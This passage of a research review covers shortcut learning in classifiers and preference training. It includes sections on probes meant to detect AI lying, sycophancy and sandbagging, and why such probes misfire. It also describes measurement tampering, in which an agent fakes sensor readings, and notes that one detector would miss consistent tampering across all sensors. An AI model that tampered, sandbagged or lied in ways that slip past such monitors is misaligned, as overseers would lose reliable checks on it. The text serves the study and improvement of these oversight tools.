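Requiring disagreement in both directions also excludes some unwanted pairs of rules. In the code example, one head could predict "code" only for Spanish code, while the other predicted it for anything that was Spanish or contained code. These heads would disagree on every conflict example, but always in the same direction, so their loss would be high. For unbalanced data sets, however, Daniels and colleagues use a variant that pools the two directions and would not exclude this pair.

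Two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, make stronger assumptions about the unlabelled data.

| Method | What the loss rewards on unlabelled data | Mix rates at which the two correct rules have the lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent answers | 50%, if each cue's two values are equally common |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every example | 100% |
| ACE | Disagreement on at least a chosen share | Any at or above the chosen share |

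Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets in which two cues always agreed in the labelled examples, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. The results largely matched the table. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT had its best at 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. ACE with a bound of 50% beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

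They also tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds pictures, where a few labelled examples do break the correlation. Worst-group accuracy here is measured on identifying the bird.

| Method | Accuracy of bird rule | Accuracy of background rule | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
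| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's advantage over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs, but its advantage on the background rule is much larger. Recovering the background rule matters because a person can choose between the rules only if the algorithm has found both. In all these tests, the researchers used the true test labels to match each head to a cue. They did not test asking a person to choose.

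ACE also did fairly well at detecting measurement tampering, where an AI agent interferes with sensors so that they report a good outcome. The labelled examples come from a setting where the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" coincide. In the simulated data, the agent tampers only when the outcome is bad, so the two rules disagree only when the outcome is bad but the sensors report a good one. The wanted head can therefore be identified without asking anyone, because it is the one that predicts "bad" when the two heads disagree. On one of two tasks, ACE came within a percentage point of the best method at ranking real successes above faked ones. On the other, it was behind the best method but well ahead of two simple baselines. The best method looks for sensors that contradict one another, which would not work against an agent that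 tampered with all of them consistently.

ACE depends on a good choice of bound. If the bound exceeds the true mix rate, the algorithm has to produce false disagreements. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many bounds and taking the highest one that doesn't substantially worsen the loss on held-out data. They set the threshold for a substantial worsening using information about the true mix rate, which a developer would not have.

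The heads can also disagree over something irrelevant, because they only have to fit the labelled photographs and differ on some of the unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled faces also have different lighting, the second head might follow the word in ordinary light and reverse its answers in dim light, leaving the person to choose between two wrong rules.

### Removing features a person judges irrelevant

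In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked inside the classifier instead. They trained classifiers on only the male professors and female nurses from the biographies mentioned earlier, then tested them on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifiers were linear probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Their method, SHIFT, requires a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions are also called features, but they are internal to the model, and each may correspond to a recognisable concept or to none. SHIFT has four steps:

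1. Estimate how much each internal feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.
3. Set the features the person judges irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

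In the first step, the researchers use gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if each feature were switched off, because switching features off one at a time and measuring the change would be slow. In the simplest version, the estimated change for a feature with activation a is −a times the slope of the loss with respect to a.

This gave 67 internal features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. Many of these promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The table shows the results on the balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that did not use gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

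| Classifier | Profession (Pythia) | Profession (Gemma) | Gender (Pythia) | Gender (Gemma) | Worst group (Pythia) | Worst group (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing features | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
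| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Retraining on the same male professors and female nurses did not restore the classifier's reliance on gender, presumably because little information about gender was still available to it.

Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that its results depended heavily on features tied to individual tokens. Removing only the 10 features at the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model considers its context, gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 76% to 58.5%.

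They then tried the task without the autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on an early layer. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A probe trained on the layer used in the original experiment reached 86.5% accuracy.

The critics conclude that these biographies are too easy a test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT fails. A word filter can remove gender from the biographies, but it could not remove a shortcut that depends on the meaning of a whole passage. But the filter works only if the developer already knows that gender is the shortcut, while SHIFT requires only that someone recognise gender as irrelevant when they see it. That advantage is small here, since anyone who read a few of the training biographies would notice that all the nurses were women.

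In an online comment, Marks says the intended use is for cases where a structural obstacle prevents a developer from collecting data that separate the cues. For example, a model may be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the person believes.

Later work turned SHIFT into an automated test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge had limited influence on how the autoencoders compared. *SAEBench* (2025) compares the edited classifier with both the biased one and one trained directly on the intended concept. By that standard, removing features from the Pythia classifier closed 86% of the accuracy gap before retraining. Both tests choose features using information about the known shortcut,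 so they measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts, not whether a person could spot an unexpected shortcut.

### Blocking the most surprising change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues replace the person's judgement with an assumption about what a shortcut looks like during fine-tuning. They start from the premise that "spurious means surprising", and also assume that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while the intended task involves many skills that push in different directions. If so, the largest single direction in the weight change should be the shortcut.

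Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds that direction in each weight matrix that changed. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the pretrained one, this time subtracting the part of each gradient that lies along the direction. Anything the pretrained model already represented along that direction remains, so the method blocks only new reliance on it.

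One test of GRASP used a language model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP eliminated those answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

Blocking the largest direction would probably not help with Spanish code and English prose. Telling code from prose is a single contrast, as is telling Spanish from English, so neither is a varied task. The largest direction might combine the two contrasts, in which case blocking it would also prevent the model from learning about code.

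### What each method has to know

Each method needs different information, and what the developer already has largely determines which ones are possible.

| Method | Intended cue | Shortcut | Conflict examples | Person's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the cue | Described in words | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed after writing the prompt |
| Intensifying the cue | Known well enough to exaggerate | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed after writing the examples |
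| Counterexamples or a third cell | Known well enough to label by | Known well enough to find exceptions | Labelled | Needed for the labels |
| *UNMASK* | Not needed beyond the labels | Proposed by a language model | Labelled, somewhere in the training data | Not needed |
| ACE | Not needed until the final choice | Not needed | Unlabelled | A few answers |
| SHIFT | Understood by the person | Recognised on inspection | Not needed | Dozens of internal features |
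| GRASP | Assumed to be varied | Assumed to be surprising | Not needed | Advisable as a check |

A developer who can describe the intended cue should probably start by naming it in the classifier's instructions, since this takes almost no effort. This does little for a probe, which can't follow instructions. For probes, the evidence better supports adding counterexamples, and even a modest number can help in a large training set.

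Checking the result is harder than it looks from the table, because it requires labelled conflict examples. The researchers had them, so they could report that SHIFT raised accuracy from 62% to 93%, or that a third cell worked in 69% of cases. A developer without any could apply SHIFT or GRASP but could not measure whether it had worked. A few dozen such examples would be enough to tell a classifier that follows code from one that follows Spanish, even though that is too few to train on.

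## Detectors for deception and sycophancy

Developers want classifiers that warn them when a language model lies, flatters its users, or deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). Training one requires examples of the behaviour, and good examples are scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Many cases are unclear even when researchers stage the deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had to discard 766 of the 1,995 responses in the four data sets they used because an AI judge had marked them as ambiguous.

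Developers therefore produce examples on purpose. They can tell the model to lie, have another model write the lies, or look in situations where the behaviour is common. Any of these methods can add a second cue that also predicts the label. A detector that learns this cue will still do well on held-out examples from the same source. In use, it will miss cases that lack the cue, and it may raise false alarms when the cue appears without the behaviour.

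The researchers who ranked the 37 text cues describe two ways this could happen. Both are hypothetical.

Training on human feedback could teach a model to flatter users who seek validation, and almost nobody else. A developer who collects the model's own sycophantic replies would then get almost only conversations with such users, so the detector may learn to recognise the users instead of the sycophancy. For example, in 10,000 conversations, the model might flatter all 1,000 users who seek validation and 50 of the other 9,000. A detector of validation-seeking would catch 1,000 of the 1,050 sycophantic replies with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 99.5%. A developer who checked 200 random conversations would find, on average, only one of the 50 it missed. If the company later trained the model to stop flattering validation-seekers, the detector would flag 1,000 honest conversations and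 catch no sycophancy.

In the other scenario, a developer has no on-policy examples of sandbagging (ones the model produced itself in ordinary operation), so the developer builds an elaborate off-policy pipeline to generate examples. The detector may learn to recognise the pipeline's output rather than sandbagging. No text in actual use comes from the pipeline, so the detector would then flag nothing, and the developer could not distinguish this result from that of a model that never sandbagged.

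*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder version of this in real classifiers, which were trained on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. The classifiers often treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. An internal feature that responds to such instructions was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic data sets, and those examples were mostly harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained, performance fell on several synthetic test sets but hardly changed on the human one, because the cue had improved scores only on data where formatting instructions also tended to accompany harmless requests.

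### Lying and sycophancy rank low

A second cue does the most damage when it is stronger than the intended one. In Qwen3-1.7B, lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and AI self-reference (a writer's mention of being an AI) were among the weakest of the 37 cues. For probes, lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer, but harmfulness did not. A classifier could rely more on the other cue than on lying even when every sentence was false, as in the passage about clockwork tides.

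The researchers repeated the contests for the safety-related cues on Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. All of these cues became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive with other cues, while the rest mostly stayed weak. The effects were generally smaller for probes. The larger model also belongs to a newer generation, so size may not explain the whole change.

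The ranking may understate how detectable deception is, because these classifiers looked for false claims in passages that another model had written. A deception detector usually reads the lying model's own activations, which may also reflect what that model knows or has been told to do. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71, though only for lies that a prompt had asked for.

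### Training a probe on instructions to deceive

A widely used deception probe, which Apollo Research introduced in 2025, can be trained without any real lies. The developer takes a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The developer then drops the last five tokens of each reply and trains a probe on the activations from the remaining tokens to classify which instruction came before.

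Both classes contain the same replies, so the probe cannot separate the classes by topic or wording. But the label records only which instruction the model received, and in the training data the model never decides to deceive anyone.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such instruction-pair probes on ten data sets of responses that the model Gemma 2 9B had written itself. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers write as AUROC. It equals the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one:

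AUC = P(score of deceptive response > score of honest response),

with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank honest responses as the more deceptive ones.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
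| Best probe for each data set, chosen on that data set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The probes in the last row came from instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. Picking the best of many probes on the test data exaggerates the gain, because some will do well by luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half, where it came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data for 16 known types of deception, the probe made for each type beat the standard probe on 12. Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help, though unevenly.

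Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and none of the other choices accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. That is possible, but the two classes differ only in the instruction, so its wording should matter most whether a probe detects intent or just the role that the prompt describes.

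The standard probe's mistakes suggest that it learned a cue other than deception. It flagged many harmless fiction-writing examples as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer about software problems when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson whose prompt allowed it to omit or downplay information. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the data set where they saw this pattern, the probe's AUC was 0.374, below the chance level of 0.5.

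*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports similar false alarms. Apollo's probes often flagged a model when it was openly sarcastic, rehearsing a deceptive line as an actor, or translating one.

### Tracing failures to a competing cue

False alarms like these suggest that a probe follows the wrong cue but don't show which one. Researchers need conflict examples for each suspected cue to identify it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built such examples and tested eight earlier probes on them.

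Researchers asked models factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes separated the true and false answers well. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

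Another test used true answers that broke the prompt's instructions and false answers that followed them. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answer would be either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
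|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe scored above chance on the obedience test, and its developers had deliberately reversed its direction. The others had evidently learned to associate truth with following instructions. The instruction-pair data may contribute to this, because a true reply obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to deceive.

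The last row is the researchers' own probe. They added training questions on which the system prompt ordered a false answer, and they labelled both possible answers by truth, so truth and obedience conflicted during training. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. The improvement under the same character prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. The new probe also trained on an additional topic, which may explain some of the improvement, but the comparison links at least part of the earlier probes' failure to specific competing cues. Obedience may not be the only cue involved, because the model also assigned a higher probability to the false answer on the added questions.

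In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two others, which set truth against the answer's probability and against a character's private belief. But under the same character prompt, it scored only 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues think the probe follows another cue, which they haven't identified.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a perfect confound. A model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels for both. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that scores an AUROC of a for the true bit must score 1 − a for the answer the task calls for.

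In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a retained copy of it.

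In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes on Llama-3.1-8B both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this kind of confound caused the failures of published probes. Showing that would require tests on those probes' own training data.

### Poor transfer between kinds of deception

Other studies find that probes fail on new kinds of deception, but they provide less direct evidence about the cause. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's lies in role-play and tested it on other scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 when the model had to report whether it had traded on inside information, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

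They then divided the activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. A language model described each of the first 100 components and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing components using labels from the new scenarios gave 0.929 and 0.832. The ratings closed 78% of the gap to those scores on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging.

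Yoo and Skapars infer that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-play data. The components it weighted most included one for a forceful style and one for an explicit "no" rather than an admission. But the rater also gave a low score to a component that seemed to contrast medical leave with project status, and the search with labels chose that component for both insider trading and sandbagging. A direction that looks like a surface cue can apparently transfer, unless its description was wrong. Nobody disabled these components to test their effect, so the explanation for the original failure is likely but unconfirmed.

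*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three probes with a perfect AUROC on held-out data similar to their training data. On two other data sets combined, the best probe reached 0.722. In one of these sets, as in training, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, and nearly every probe scored above 0.95. In the other set, the deception was in the answer itself, and none scored above 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect differences in the prompt rather than deception. Model size is another possible explanation, since Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on the set with deceptive answers when applied to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

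Sycophancy probes have a similar problem. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that five sycophancy data sets fell into two groups. Probes transferred well within a group and poorly between groups. Each group might have its own shortcut, or the groups might contain different behaviours that are both called sycophancy.

The second possibility is realistic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement with a user's false claim, genuine agreement with a true one, and exaggerated praise. Agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 would be sycophantic, but agreeing that it is 6 would be genuine. A developer who leaves genuine agreement out of the training data may end up with a detector of agreement in general. To avoid the validation-seeking shortcut as well, the developer would need to include honest replies to validation-seekers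 and sycophantic replies to other users.

Researchers can also rule out suspected cues one at a time. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that the presence of the word "user" predicted sycophancy with only 50% to 56% accuracy, so that word can't explain the accuracy of the paper's probes, though other vocabulary still could.

### Objections and other causes of failure

A perfect confound is an extreme case. Ordinary data usually contain some exceptions to a shortcut, and even a modest number of them can lead a classifier to learn the intended cue. This objection applies to the sycophancy scenario, since a careful search would probably find a few flattered users who weren't seeking validation. It is weaker for sandbagging if every positive example has to come from the same pipeline. Classifiers can also learn imperfect correlations, as with Bricken and colleagues' formatting cue.

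More varied data should also weaken shortcuts, but only if it breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the intended cue. When Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on the more varied prompts from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, the probe with 129,776 training responses scored lowest on obedience. Adding orders to answer falsely helped because it put truth and obedience in conflict.

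Some failures don't involve a competing cue. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set the threshold for Apollo's probe. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. Labels can also be wrong, because a model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it now believes the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing models trained to say false things believe otherwise.

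They therefore trained 13 models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold was now in the wrong place. The "Did you lie?" probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This probe learned from the model's own replies, while the instruction-pair probe learned from inserted text. Training on the model's own replies may therefore have helped, but the follow-up question could also explain the difference.

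Cooney and colleagues also prompted the original models, without fine-tuning, to hide a belief about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was still close to chance, so fine-tuning cannot be the main reason it failed on this behaviour. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned models. Neither result identifies a competing cue.

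## Preference training and learned behaviour

A detector that relies on the wrong cue misses lies or raises false alarms. If a model's behaviour also depends on which of several competing cues it learns, learning the wrong one could change what the model recommends, writes or does.

Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour with pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Some use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to score higher. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model and makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, using the original chatbot as a reference. In both cases the preferred answers may share properties other than quality, such as length or agreement with the user. Learning such a property can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which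 a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations because that goal also fitted its training.

### Choosing hotels by street number

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance from the destination, star rating and amenities. Seven other fields did not affect it: street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, however, a program set these fields to have a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value.

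After training on 5,000 pairs in which seven fields tracked the hotels' value, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the fields no longer tracked value, and to 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. A model that followed only those fields would have been wrong almost every time in the reversed test, so this model used both the fields and other information about the hotels.

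Some of the seven fields would matter to a real traveller and are irrelevant here only because the formula for true value leaves them out. The pretrained model may already have favoured recently renovated hotels.

### How an irrelevant feature gains weight

Moya and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Take one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Let Δ_c and Δ_s be the differences in these features between the preferred and the rejected answer, and let w_c and w_s be the changes that training makes to their weights. The DPO loss for a pair is then

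−ln σ(β(w_cΔ_c + w_sΔ_s)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start both changes are zero, so the first training step changes w_s in proportion to the average of Δ_s. If preferred answers are longer on average, length gains weight immediately.

That weight could still disappear later. For small margins, setting the average gradient to zero gives the final value

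w_s = (2/β) (Cμ_s − Rμ_c) / (CS − R²),

where μ_c and μ_s are the averages of Δ_c and Δ_s, C and S are the averages of their squares, and R is the average of their product. The irrelevant feature can gain weight through a mean difference between preferred and rejected answers (μ_s), or through its correlation with the relevant feature (R), which Moya and colleagues call leakage. The table gives examples with C = S = 1 and μ_c = 0.1, and leaves out the common factor 2/β.

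| | μ_s | R | w_c | w_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Leakage only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Both, in balance | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

With leakage alone, the irrelevant feature gets a negative weight. It rises with the relevant feature but has the same average in preferred and rejected answers, so subtracting some of it improves the prediction.

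Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is "generically" not zero, which allows for exceptions like the last row, where the irrelevant feature equals half the relevant one plus independent noise. That feature correlates with quality but gets no weight in this linear model because it adds no information about the choice. The hotel model, however, had to work out each hotel's value from several facts, and it probably did so imperfectly. The seven irrelevant fields encoded the value more directly, so they could make up for its mistakes.

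### Why more of the same data does not help

The formula for w_s contains only averages over the training distribution. Additional pairs from that distribution give a more accurate estimate of these averages but don't change them.

Moya and colleagues therefore split the loss of performance in use into two parts. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows. The error from the change in distribution remains even with unlimited data. If the relevant features keep the same averages, the change in the training objective is approximately

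(β/2) × w_s × (change in μ_s),

so reliance on an irrelevant feature does little harm until that feature's relation to quality changes.

They also trained small neural networks on features that a random nonlinear function had mixed. Accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. More data did help networks use the better of two cues in Paren's parity experiments, where the obstacle was learning the harder cue. Here, using the irrelevant features improves predictions on the training distribution, however many examples there are.

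### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of answers with the same true value but different irrelevant features. The developer randomly labels one answer as preferred, or includes the pair twice with opposite labels. The DPO loss stays the same.

Suppose the model favours one answer of a tie by a margin of m nats. The average loss over the two labels is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)],

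which is lowest at m = 0. At a margin of 2 nats, the label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The two labels therefore don't cancel, and on average they pull the margin towards zero. Since the relevant features are the same in both answers, only the weights on the irrelevant ones can shrink.

If the irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, ties reduce the weight on them to at most

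a / (a + (1 − a)r)

of its former size. Here a is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, and r is the variance of the irrelevant features in the ties divided by their variance in the ordinary pairs. With r = 5, a training set with 10% ties leaves at most 64% of the weight, and one with 30% ties leaves at most 32%.

In the hotel experiment, the ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value. For informative ties, the researchers gave one hotel the best settings of the irrelevant fields and the other the worst. For uninformative ties, they set those fields according to each hotel's value, as before, so the two hotels differed little. Ties made up 30% of the training set.

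| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the extra data alone cannot explain the advantage of informative ties. In a separate set of runs, training with 10% ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to 75.5%, and training with 50% ties raised it to 86.4%.

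Oddly, informative ties worked better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. This may be because the ties moved all seven fields together. Such ties penalise the fields' combined effect, but the model could still keep a positive weight on lobby size and a negative one on renovation year. Those weights would do harm only when the fields vary separately.

### Choosing which ties to use

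In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) asked which ties help most. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, and otherwise its effect grows with the margin between the scores. They therefore scored every candidate tie with a model trained on ordinary pairs and kept those with the largest margins. This method does not require knowing which features are irrelevant. Their proof that it is the best margin-based selection assumes that the differences between tied answers are normally distributed.

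They tested this on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the preferred answer was always the safe one of a pair, but the researchers inserted up to eight blue diamonds into each answer and usually put more in the safe one. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, Llama 3.2 1B reached the following accuracies:

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
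|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Without ties, the model scored 30.5% on the reversed hotel pairs. Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another developer, scored 12.7%. A larger model therefore does not necessarily rely less on irrelevant fields, though the Qwen3-4B result comes from a single run.

The remedy lowers accuracy when the irrelevant feature predicts the training labels. With all 2,000 available ties, accuracy on emoji pairs with the original correlation fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

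Developers could also add ties while training a model further after it has learned the shortcut, instead of retraining from the original model. This worked better with few ties and worse with many. With 100 hotel ties, further training reached 67.3% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 55.9% for retraining. With all 2,000, it reached 80.2%, compared with 95.3%. The researchers measured the average squared margin between hotels of equal value, which should be zero. It was 27.4 without ties. With all 2,000 ties, it was 0.5 after retraining and 32.8 after further training. Further training improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to the irrelevant fields.

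### The difficulty of finding true ties

In these experiments, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without changing an answer's value. Developers working with ordinary preference data would need another way to find ties. They could let annotators mark two answers as equally good, or ask a model to rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality. If these pairs are varied enough, they can reduce reliance on features nobody has thought to list.

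Annotators can be wrong about which answers are equally good. If they overrate long answers, the longer of two answers they call equal will tend to be worse, and training on that pair teaches the model that length makes up for lower quality. Ties from careful annotators can correct for the habits of hasty ones, but not for an error that the careful annotators share.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, look for existing ties in preference data. They train a model on new facts, then use reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in style. Ordinary DPO would make these correct answers less probable.

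The method uses another language model as a judge to find pairs whose rejected answer is not factually wrong, then reverses their labels and reduces their weight. If a share p of the rejected answers is factually wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight p/(1 − p). With p = 1/3 the weight is ½, and the average push towards the reference style is 1/3 − (2/3 × ½) = 0. With the same reference answers, this method improved accuracy on questions about long stories, while ordinary DPO did not. The method relies on the judge being right about the facts and on the difference in style being similar in every pair. It also cancels only the mean difference in style, and only at the start of training, so the model can still learn to favour the reference style because it correlates with accuracy.

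### Does behaviour follow the same cue as a label?

The study that ranked the 37 text cues also tested trained behaviour, using an earlier set of 21 cues. Models learned to respond differently to the two classes, for example in tone, instead of answering X or Y. If a model learns to respond cheerfully to Spanish code and gloomily to English prose, its tone in response to Spanish prose shows which cue it follows.

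They summarise the results as an inheritance margin, 2r − 1, where r is the share of cases in which the behaviour follows the classifier's cue. A margin of +1 means that the behaviour always follows the classifier's cue, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that it always follows the other cue. The margin was +0.80 for DPO and +0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning, so the behaviour followed the classifier's cue in about 90% of cases with either method. For safety-related behaviours, the margin was +0.83 for refusal (about 92% of cases), +0.60 for caution (about 80%) and +0.56 for disclosure (about 78%).

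When the researchers trained a reward model on preferences in which quality and style varied together, it relied on the style cue that classifiers had also favoured. The inheritance margins come only from pairs of cues with a clear winner, so they provide little evidence about closely matched cues.

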